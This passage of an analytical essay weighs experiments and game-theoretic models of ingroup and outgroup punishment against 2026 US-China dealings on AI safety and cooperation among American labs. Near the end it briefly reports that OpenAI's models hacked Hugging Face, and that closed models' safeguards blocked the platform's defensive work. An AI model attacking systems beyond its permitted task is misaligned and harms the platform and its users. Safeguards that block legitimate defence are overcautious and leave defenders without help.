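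When groups are not involved, people seem to respond more reliably to help than to harm. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* reports consistent evidence across two studies that people repaid help, but not that they repaid harm. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, participants became more generous after a partner's kind act and were surprisingly forgiving after an unkind one. Group bias would therefore have to reverse this tendency for people to repay outsiders' harm more strongly than their help. That could happen between bitter rivals, but the research on group reciprocity hasn't shown it.

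### Nasty neighbours

The view that cooperation will hold within blocs also assumes that insiders are relatively safe from one another. Romano, Gross and De Dreu tested a version of this assumption in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, with 12,863 people from 51 countries. An attacker and a defender each had 10 units and decided how many to spend on a contest. An attacker who spent more than the defender took whatever the defender had left. Both players lost what they spent, so the pair did best if neither spent anything.

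People fought harder against compatriots than against foreigners, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Attackers spent about 0.35 units more against compatriots than against foreigners and people of unknown nationality, and defenders spent about 0.28 more. These effects are small, but they went in the same direction in all 51 countries, including the United States and China. People also fought less with opponents from more distant countries. In Kenya, the Luo and the Kikuyu, two ethnic groups with a history of violent conflict, followed the same general pattern.

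In a further study in Britain, participants trusted compatriots with more money and returned more to them in a trust game, but also attacked them harder in the contest. How much someone favoured compatriots in the trust game did not help to predict how hard they attacked them. Foreigners therefore got less reciprocity, as the premise predicts, but also less aggression.

Romano, Gross and De Dreu link the aggression to competition for status and scarce resources. It was stronger among people who thought they had low status in their own country or felt they were competing with compatriots for resources. By this reasoning, rival American labs would make some of the fiercest attempts to gain an advantage over each other, even if they all felt loyal to the United States.

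The contest involved no offence, so it measures competition, not punishment. The last experiment in the series, however, let people pay to reduce others' earnings after a public goods game. Participants took more from low-earning insiders than from low-earning outsiders, but among high earners they took more from outsiders. A leading American lab might therefore be most aggressive towards smaller American rivals, while a Chinese lab that was behind might be most hostile to the American leader. The smaller American labs might also resent a Chinese leader more than an American one. Stability inside a bloc would then depend partly on how unequal its developers were and on which country was ahead.

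### How much of the premise survives

| Study | Design | Harsher on | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiller and colleagues | Observers, rival clubs and parties | Outsiders | 3.85 points against 1.99 |
| Xiang and colleagues | Observers, imagined friends and strangers | Offenders whose victim was in the observer's position | 32 yuan against 24 |
| Loustau and colleagues | Victims, artificial teams | Outsiders | About 2 cents |
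| Loustau and colleagues | Victims, views on abortion | Outsiders | 42% against 29% |
| Rullo and colleagues | Competitive game, artificial groups | Insiders in ratings only | No such difference in retaliation |
| Kitakaji and Inaba | Two trios over 20 rounds | Neither | 0.59 points for insiders, 0.49 for outsiders |
| Romano, Gross and De Dreu | Contest without an offence | Insiders | About 0.35 units in attack |

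People often punish outsiders more than insiders for wronging them or another insider. The gap is clearest between groups that already dislike each other, so it is relevant to the United States and China. But part of the gap is a penalty for being an outsider, which people would impose even on an outsider who had kept every rule.

The premise also requires people to respond more strongly to an outsider's bad acts than to equally good ones, and by a wider margin than with insiders. A weak version of this is plausible, because people often punish outsiders somewhat more and help them somewhat less, and the two biases add up. The stronger claim, that most of the bias is in punishment, has little support. When Loustau and colleagues measured reward and punishment on one scale, outsiders did slightly worse on both. An experiment that used one scale with American and Chinese participants, and made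 both rewarding and punishing costly, would be a much better test.

For now, it is safer to assume that people treat outsiders slightly worse, whatever the outsiders do. An American official with this bias would retaliate slightly too hard after a Chinese breach and give slightly too little in return for a Chinese favour, and a Chinese official might do the same to the United States. Either mistake would matter little if made once, but the two governments would have many chances to repeat it.

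## What biased punishment does to repeated cooperation

When two governments deal with each other for years, each reacts to the other's responses. Four simple calculations illustrate what might happen if blocs overreact to harm, care too little about outsiders, retaliate over false alarms or neglect foreign victims. The numbers are invented, so the calculations help to compare the biases but can't predict what the United States or China will do.

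### Replies that grow and replies that shrink

Suppose each bloc answers harm with 1.2 times as much harm, and help with 0.7 times as much help. If China does the United States one unit of harm, perhaps by barring an American product, the United States replies with 1.2 units, China answers with 1.44, and the harm keeps growing. If China instead begins with one unit of help, such as a warning about a dangerous flaw, the United States returns 0.7 units, China returns 0.49, and the help shrinks towards zero.

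| Reply | Size if the exchange began with harm | Size if it began with help |
|---|---|---|
| Opening act | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 0.17 |

Each pair of replies multiplies the harm by both blocs' multipliers, so the dispute escalates only if the product of the two is above 1. If Washington responds with 1.2 times the harm it suffered and Beijing with 0.8 times, the product is 0.96 and the dispute slowly dies out. If Beijing responds with 0.9 times instead, the product is 1.08 and the dispute grows, even though Beijing always does less harm than it has just suffered.

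People can also punish outsiders more than insiders without causing escalation, because escalation depends on how large a punishment is relative to the harm that provoked it. The Swiss students who judged defectors punished a rival's defection about 55% more than a fellow supporter's. If people normally answer an insider's harm with a punishment half its size, punishing outsiders 55% more raises that punishment to 0.78 times the harm, so disputes between groups still fade.

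It is uncertain whether people overreact in this sense. *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take*, by the psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues, reports five experiments in which people took turns dividing money. They repaid giving in equal measure but responded to taking more selfishly, even when both acts had led to the same division. Keysar concludes in Medical Xpress' *The more you take the more you lose* (2008) that taking "escalates". *An Experimental Study of Asymmetric Reciprocity* reports that Offerman found in 2002 that people are more likely to hurt someone who meant them harm than to help someone who meant them well. By contrast, other research found that people repay help more reliably than harm. These experiments tested individuals, so they don't show what happens between rival groups.

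### How much patience an agreement needs

In the second calculation, each bloc chooses in every round whether to develop AI safely or to race. Each receives 3 units if both develop safely and 1 if both race. If only one races, it receives 5 and the other receives nothing. A bloc that races alone gains 2 units that round compared with mutual safety. If the other bloc then retaliates by racing forever, the first bloc loses 2 units in every later round.

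Whether a government gains by cheating depends on its discount factor, δ, the value it puts on a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, a payoff one round away counts for 90% as much as it would now, and a payoff two rounds away counts for 81%. A government has a low δ if it is impatient or thinks the two sides may soon stop dealing with each other.

Let w be the weight that a government gives to the other bloc's payoff. Permanent cooperation is then worth (3 + 3w)/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth 5 now and (1 + w) in each later round. Cooperation is at least as good when

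δ ≥ (2 − 3w) / (4 − w)

The last column of the table gives the average length of the relationship if δ is simply the chance of another round.

| Weight on the other bloc (w) | Lowest δ that sustains safety | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| −0.2 | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| −0.5 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| −1 | 1.00 | No number is enough |

A government with a w of −1 cares only about being ahead, so no agreement can benefit both sides. Milder hostility matters much less if both governments expect to deal with each other for a long time. Very strong goodwill is also a problem, because a bloc with a w above 0.25 would prefer to stay safe even while its rival raced, and the rival would have no reason to believe the bloc's threat to retaliate.

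A round lasts as long as it takes to discover cheating, so inspections that shorten this time can make up for hostility. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that the contest will end, which makes δ 0.7 per year. An indifferent government (w = 0) would keep the agreement if the other side could discover cheating within 1.9 years. For a mildly hostile government (w = −0.2), the limit is 1.3 years. Discovering cheating about seven months sooner would therefore offset the hostility.

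These thresholds show only that cooperation can last. Permanent mutual racing can last too, because a bloc gains nothing by becoming safe alone. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* points out that the theorems behind such calculations don't predict that people will cooperate. In its experiment, 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a 7 in 8 chance of another round against the same partner. Players cooperated 49% to 61% of the time in versions where a cooperative strategy could sustain itself and 32% of the time in a version where it couldn't.

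The players also divided money with a stranger at the end, so the researchers could compare their generosity with their earlier choices. When the payoffs strongly favoured cooperation, generosity didn't seem to be a key factor in who cooperated. That fits the small effect of w, although the players weren't members of rival groups.

### A race with a finish line

The patience calculation uses the same payoffs in every round. But the first developer to build a sufficiently powerful AI system might win a prize so large that later retaliation would hardly matter. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such a race, in which developers must complete a fixed number of steps. Unsafe developers move s times as fast as safe ones, but a developer that is always unsafe has a probability r of a setback that wipes out its gains. The paper then simulates a population in which developers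 tend to copy whoever is doing better.

If the prize is large and close, the result depends on two thresholds for r, the probability that an unsafe developer loses the prize. When everyone is unsafe, the prize comes s times sooner, so universal safety is better for everyone only when r is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize instead of half, so safety spreads only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. When r is between them, unsafe development takes over even though everyone would be better off if all were safe.

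Han and colleagues also included developers who start safe and then copy their rival's last move. In a long race, where regular income matters more than the final prize, these developers can compete with unsafe ones. In a short race they make no difference, because the unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round and keeps it. If American and Chinese leaders believe they are in a short race, even unbiased retaliation may come too late to deter them.

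People seem to copy an unsafe rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played companies racing in pairs. An unsafe move took a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and had a higher immediate payoff, but it increased the chance that the player would lose everything after winning or tying. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

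The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. The rival's last move predicted players' choices better. When a player had just played safe and was level with the rival, the odds of an unsafe move were almost twice as high if the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but less consistently. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that neither proves cause and effect. Still, the experiment suggests that one unsafe move can lead to another without any hostility between groups.

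### False alarms

A bloc may also retaliate against an unsafe move that never happened. Suppose both blocs keep an agreement, but in each round there is a 5% chance that one will wrongly accuse the other, and the same chance the other way round. The chance of at least one false accusation is then 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If every accusation leads to L rounds of mutual racing before both sides become safe again, the share of safe rounds is

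1 / (1 + 0.0975L)

Shorter retaliation preserves more safe rounds but is a weaker deterrent. The last column of the next table shows how high δ must be to deter cheating if the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, w is zero, and inspectors catch every real breach.

| Rounds of retaliation (L) | Share of rounds that are safe | Lowest δ that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | None is high enough |
| 2 | 84% | 0.72 |
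| 5 | 67% | 0.57 |
| 10 | 51% | 0.55 |
| Permanent | 0% in the long run | 0.55 |

If both governments have a δ above 0.72, lengthening retaliation from two rounds to ten sacrifices cooperation in a third of all rounds and deters no additional cheating. With perfect monitoring, even the threat of permanent retaliation would sacrifice no cooperation, because a bloc deterred from cheating would never be falsely accused and so would never face retaliation.

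Suspicion of outsiders could make false accusations more common, and a wish for retribution could make retaliation last longer. If suspicion doubled the rate of false accusations from 5% to 10%, the share of safe rounds would fall to 72% if each accusation led to two rounds of retaliation, and to 34% if it led to ten. If better inspections lowered the rate to 1%, 83% of rounds would be safe even with ten rounds of retaliation.

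Ambrus and Greiner, in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, tested how such errors affect punishment. They put 339 people into groups of three for 50 rounds. Each round, a member could keep 20 tokens or put them into a common account, which paid every member 10 tokens for each contribution. In half of the conditions, the public record had a 10% chance of showing a contributor as having kept the tokens. Standard punishment took away three tokens for each one the punisher spent, and severe punishment took away six. The table gives average earnings per round after all punishment costs.

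| Punishment available | Accurate records | Records with errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.80 | 22.02 |
| Standard | 23.66 | 19.10 |
| Severe | 25.45 | 23.48 |

With accurate records, earnings rose as punishment became harsher. When records contained errors, groups with standard punishment earned less than groups with none, although in a direct comparison this difference could be due to chance. People who had contributed but were punished anyway were less likely to contribute in the next round.

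Severe punishment worked better than standard punishment even when the records contained errors. It raised contributions from 9.6 to 16.0 tokens, a gain that roughly offset the damage from the punishment. The false-alarm calculation leaves out this benefit because it starts with two blocs that already comply. If many developers would otherwise cheat, a severe sanction may be worth some mistakes.

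Cooperation also depends on who decides whether to punish. Ambrus and Greiner (2019) found in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* that cooperation and earnings were higher when group members voted on punishment than when individuals decided alone, even with imperfect monitoring. Two hostile blocs can't settle a dispute by majority vote, but they could let a panel that included other countries decide whether a breach had occurred.

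People can also cope with errors by being patient with apparent offenders. In Fudenberg and colleagues' main experiments, the computer reversed one move in eight, and players couldn't tell whether a partner had meant to defect. When the payoffs supported cooperation, players kept cooperating 63% to 77% of the time after a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. The players who did best typically ignored a first defection, and many tried to return to cooperation after retaliating.

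The same leniency would help the blocs greatly. If each retaliated only after accusing the other in two successive rounds, false alarms would start a conflict only about once in 210 rounds, and about 95% of rounds would be safe even if retaliation lasted ten rounds. But a bloc could then cheat every second round without triggering retaliation. Officials may also find it harder to be lenient with foreigners, since people seem to judge outsiders more harshly than insiders when guilt is uncertain.

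Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Cycles of Conflict* models distrust between two groups. Conflicts begin when one side mistakes a good action for a bad one. After a long conflict, people realise that it probably began by mistake and that its continuation reveals little about the other side. Someone then tries a friendly act, which ends the conflict. People who assume the worst of outsiders would presumably take longer to realise this, so retaliation would last longer.

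### Neglected foreign victims

The fourth calculation concerns developers rather than governments. Suppose a developer can gain 10 units by skipping a safety test, and the fine if this harms someone is 30. If the developer's government imposes the fine half the time when the victims are domestic, the expected fine is 15 and skipping the test loses 5 units on average. If it imposes the fine only a fifth of the time when the victims are foreign, the expected fine is 6 and skipping the test gains 4. The developer would therefore skip the test only when the likely victims are foreign, even though the rule and the fine are the same in both cases.

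The experiment in Papua New Guinea supports the claims that outsiders are less protected and that offenders know it. In principle, simply raising the fine for harm abroad above 50 would make up for the lower chance of punishment. Alternatively, the victims' government could impose its own fine of 30, and doing so in only 14% of cases would bring the total expected fine above 10.

The political scientists Fearon and Laitin describe two arrangements that could explain why ethnic groups usually live in peace. In the first, people ignore offences by members of the other group and leave that group to punish its own. In the second, people avoid starting disputes because they expect them to spread rapidly. The first arrangement fails if a government neglects foreign victims. The blocs would then have to rely on fear of escalation, which makes false alarms and overreactions more dangerous.

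### When the target can hit back

If Washington fines a Chinese developer, Beijing can respond by fining an American one. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) tested how the possibility of such retaliation affects cooperation. Students in London played a public goods game in groups of four, with 20 units each per round. In some games, members could punish one another, and anyone punished could then punish the people responsible.

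In groups that changed every round, average contributions were 3.6 units without punishment and 3.8 when targets could retaliate. In a control session where targets couldn't retaliate, punishment raised contributions from 6.9 to 10.4. Nikiforakis found that people punished less when they had to fear retaliation, which let others contribute little without consequences. In the published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), groups in which targets could retaliate also earned less than groups without punishment.

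Revenge was less common than the fear of it. Targets retaliated after a quarter of the 136 punishments in the changing groups. Just over half of those responses were as large as the original punishment, and 13% were larger, so only about one punishment in 30 provoked a harsher reply. This is limited evidence against multipliers above 1, because the original punisher could not respond and each additional point usually cost more than the last, so a long spiral could not develop.

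A longer game might not solve the problem. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite evolutionary models in which punishment, even in the long run, is less likely to raise a group's earnings if its members can retaliate. For the blocs, fear of retaliation would discourage overly harsh punishment of outsiders, but it would also discourage the victims' government from imposing the fines that the offender's government had failed to impose.

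### Sanctions and rewards in a race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds sanctions and rewards to Han and colleagues' earlier model of a short race. A safe developer can slow down a rival that has just been unsafe, or speed up one that has just been safe, but doing either also slows down the safe developer. A penalty that only takes away a round's income doesn't change the outcome of a short race, because the final prize is worth so much more.

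Sanctions can reduce unsafe development even if they slow the punisher as much as the target. In the extreme case, where a sanction halts both developers, safe developers who use it have the advantage wherever universal safety would be better for everyone. In the example with unsafe developers 1.5 times as fast, this lowers the threshold for safety to spread from 78% to 33%. An export ban that badly hurt both countries could work similarly, provided that only a real breach triggered it.

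Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver. If the difference is 0.5, the threshold falls from 78% to 67%. If a bloc cut its rewards to outsiders by 30%, the threshold would rise only to 70%, so a cut of that size would do little harm. A bigger problem is that safe developers who never reward anyone do better than those who do, so rewarding remains rare.

Strong sanctions can also suppress faster development when the risk of a setback is low enough that everyone would gain from moving faster. Rewards don't have this effect, so Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is and sanctions when the danger is clearly high.

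The model assumes that safe developers punish only real offences and that their targets never retaliate. Both assumptions favour sanctions. The Swiss students, however, also punished some rivals who had cooperated. If Beijing expected American penalties whether or not Chinese labs complied, the threat of more penalties would give it less reason to make the labs comply.

A clear threat may make punishment unnecessary. In Cimpeanu and Han's *Making an Example* (2020), some players give up part of their payoff to advertise that they have punished a defector, and some potential defectors then cooperate with them. Cooperation can spread even when advertising greatly reduces the advertisers' payoffs. But this works only if potential defectors understand the warning and believe they can avoid punishment by cooperating, and they would find that harder to believe if punishment were biased.

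### Which bias would do the most damage

Overreaction could be the worst of the four biases, because harm grows without limit once the product of the two multipliers exceeds 1. But there is little evidence that groups respond to harm with greater harm on average, and the results on counter-punishment suggest that most people don't. Lower concern for outsiders has much better experimental support, including the small preference for compatriots across 42 countries. It would probably do the least damage, since a government with a δ of 0.9 would keep the agreement whether w was 0.2 or −0.2.

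Neglect of foreign victims has the most direct evidence. It could make a safety rule useless to the people abroad it is meant to protect. But larger fines could correct it, and it doesn't by itself cause the two governments to retaliate against each other.

False alarms followed by long retaliation are probably the most serious practical danger. Ten rounds of retaliation reduce each bloc's average payoff from 3 to about 2.0, while two rounds reduce it to 2.7. Experiments clearly show that errors make punishment less useful. The evidence that group bias causes more errors or longer retaliation is weaker, and comes mostly from studies of how people judge a single offence.

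Moderate overreaction also does more harm when there are false alarms. If each bloc responds to a sanction with one half as large, a mistaken sanction of one unit leads to a total of 2 units of harm before the dispute fades. If each response is 0.8 times as large as the sanction before it, the total is 5 units, and at 0.9 times it is 10. A government could therefore respond to every sanction with a smaller one and still do a lot of damage if mistakes kept starting new disputes.

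## What US–China dealings on AI show so far

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Anyone who expected cooperation between the blocs to fail would not have predicted this, although neither government has had to give up much for it so far. Inside the United States, developers worked together on some dangers and quarrelled over others, and customers sued four of them for allegedly agreeing to slow down. The two governments share almost no safety rules yet, so nobody knows how either would punish a breach.

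### From Beijing to Shenzhen

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to begin official talks on AI. The two countries had last held such talks in May 2024, under Joe Biden. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without any.

Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the planned talks as the first devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. On 20 September, he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that chip export controls were not discussed and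 that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Xinhua, China's state news agency, published only three lines on the meeting, in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and did not mention an alert system.

Xi arrived in Washington three days later. Trump had just told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Hours later, Xi stood next to Trump and called for AI that always stays under human control.

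The two governments nevertheless announced the same two decisions when the visit ended. The White House published the American version as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ slightly.

| | White House | Chinese government |
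|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the alert channel covers | SI incidents | AI incidents |

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" ("SI") as its name for AI in general, not for the superhuman systems in the moratorium model. The White House said that both leaders had chosen the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing kept writing "AI". The difference in terms is probably harmless, but if American officials began using "SI" only for the most advanced models, the two governments could disagree about which incidents they had promised to report.

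The summit also produced a plan to improve crisis communications between the two militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the results as incremental, without a major breakthrough. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, welcomed further talks but insisted that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). So the two governments could agree to talk while disagreeing about whether the world needs common rules.

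In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover the exchange of testing methods as well as alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI take the phrase from an interview Trump gave NBC that day, in which he admitted that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump also spoke against strong regulation that day, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports.

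The other result comes from an interview Bessent gave CNBC on 20 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the agreement both as requiring humans to take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and as barring AI from acting alone in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target might break the first version and comply with the second. The agreement extends one from November 2024, in which Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. How much it adds depends on which version the leaders meant. Both Shenzhen results rest on what American officials told television interviewers, so they are weaker evidence of a commitment than the matching announcements of September.

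Trump and Xi plan to meet a fourth time in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce.

Much of the alert channel is still undefined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff it, which incidents either side would have to report or what should happen after an alert. It also reports a warning by Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A channel could shorten the retaliation that follows such a false alarm, the case in the earlier calculation, but only if officials on both sides answer it and believe what they hear. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra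 and Murphy, 2026) therefore treats regular contact as something to establish before an emergency.

### Accusations and chip controls in the same months

While these talks went on, the United States accused Chinese developers of misconduct and restricted their access to computing power.

| Date in 2026 | Talks | Accusations and restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the May summit | | A White House memo accuses Chinese entities of stealing American AI |
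| May | Trump and Xi agree to start AI talks | |
| 8 September | | US security agencies accuse six Chinese AI companies |
| 20 September | The US proposes an alert system | |
| 25–26 September | Both governments announce the dialogue and the channel | |
| 16 November | | The US announces new limits on access to AI chips |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | The chip rule takes effect |
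| Mid-December | Fourth meeting planned | |

The accusations concern distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In the White House memo, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios described "industrial-scale" campaigns to take frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In September, three US security agencies repeated the phrase and named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

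Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November). All three sources were anonymous, and each estimate favors the side it came from.

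The November chip rule closed a gap in earlier controls. Chinese developers could not freely import Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent computing power from data centres in other countries that had them. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that American exporters now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to computing power from data centres abroad. In early December, Congress was considering even stricter controls.

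These measures did not stop the talks. Beijing agreed to the incident channel less than three weeks after the September accusation, and Xi met Trump three days after the announcement of the chip rule. This suggests that the two governments do not always answer harm with greater harm.

Beijing sometimes retaliates. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need. That dispute led to a truce, which both governments extended in September, although they still disagree about rare earth supplies. Beijing may respond to the chip rule later, or in some other field. But so far the two governments seem able to keep their disputes separate from their safety talks, partly because they leave chips out of those talks.

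On a simple version of the threat hypothesis, an American who strongly fears Chinese AI should be reluctant to cooperate with China on AI. The timing of Bessent's warnings and his offer to China is somewhat hard to reconcile with this. In June, he said the biggest AI risk to the United States was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In early September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Less than two weeks later, he offered Beijing an alert system.

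One can defend the threat hypothesis in two ways. First, Bessent may have been talking for an American audience, since officials who answer to their own side have good reason to sound tough before they make a deal. Second, the alert system concerns accidents, which threaten both countries, so fear of accidents could have outweighed fear of China. The second defence is plausible, but it makes the threat hypothesis almost the same as the view that governments cooperate where they expect to gain.

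### How well cooperation works inside each bloc

Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, but on 5 December 2026 they issued a joint statement on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. They had told the US government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate danger to the public. According to Digg, The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both labs to pause this research and leave further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The labs announced no pause in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks.

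This is the best recent example of cooperation within a bloc. As the bloc view predicts, domestic rivals held back together and informed their own government. But loyalty isn't needed to explain what they did. Either company could face lawsuits and regulation if criminals used its findings, and one company's restraint would achieve little if the other published.

Chinese banks need secure cryptography too. Knowing which foreign governments learn the details, and in what order, would help, but telling London before Beijing might only mean that American intelligence agencies hope to read Chinese messages. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who opposes slowing the research, argued in December that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

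The labs agree less about regulation. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for shared rules on AI. Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Roytburg adds that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took a different position that week. The American bloc therefore had no common position to offer China, and the two executives who wanted stronger rules disagreed with their own president.

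American antitrust law can also hinder safety cooperation. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one but wanted regulators to give guidance.

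The suit suggests that courts and regulators do not always make cooperation within a bloc easy. They can enforce a safety law, but they also protect customers from companies that agree to compete less. A judge could mistake an agreement to delay a dangerous model for an agreement to keep prices high.

A law could settle the matter, but developers and safety advocates disagree about what it should contain. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Model evaluators would not need a licence under the bill, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They also had reason to worry about a passage that would override some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite that passage, according to The Next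 Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. All of these people are American, and most say they want safer AI. Given the nasty neighbour experiments, it is not surprising that compatriots argue and compete fiercely.

Help can also come from outside the bloc, and in one case a Chinese lab's model helped repair harm done by an American lab's models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so the team used a freely available Chinese model instead. Delangue's business depends on open models, so he had an interest in telling this story.

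In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that these resembled the promises Western companies had made at a summit in Seoul that May. One Chinese developer, Zhipu, had also signed the Seoul promises, alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

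The resemblance suggests that developers in both countries can agree on what responsible conduct looks like. It is much harder to tell whether the Chinese promises changed anything, because they are voluntary and Chinese regulators already require companies to submit chatbots for a security review before releasing them to the public. A Chinese lab that tests its models carefully may be honoring its commitment to other Chinese labs or simply obeying the state. Similarly, an American lab may test carefully to keep its promises or to avoid a lawsuit.

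For costly restraint, the gap between cooperation within a bloc and cooperation across blocs is smaller than the bloc view implies. The United States and China have not agreed on any limit to what their developers may build, and the American labs have not agreed on one among themselves either. The bloc view fits the evidence better on the routine exchange of sensitive information, because Anthropic and OpenAI could coordinate their handling of a dangerous discovery while the two governments were still setting up a channel for alerts.

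### What group bias might explain

A government that wanted only to stay ahead would have done most of what Washington did in 2026. Alerts required little of it and could prevent a disaster. Chip controls slow a competitor. Generals who already want to stay in charge of major military operations give up little by promising to keep humans in charge of them. Xi reasoned similarly in public, saying that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026).

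The chip rule has a strategic purpose, although at first it looks more like group bias. Its licence requirement depends on who rents the computing power, so it applies to careful Chinese developers as well as reckless ones. The Swiss students in the punishment experiment similarly took money from rival supporters who had cooperated. Unlike the students, the United States gains something, because the rule gives it more time. If American officials believe that China's army could end up using any Chinese company's models, they have no reason to exempt companies with a good safety record.

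Suspicion is easier to find than dislike in US–China dealings on AI. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported before the Washington summit that each country saw the other as the problem. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest in AI talks that July to fear of losing the race, and expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway. People who assume the worst of outsiders would read a friendly offer this way, but the commentators may simply have judged Washington correctly, since it did tighten its controls in November.

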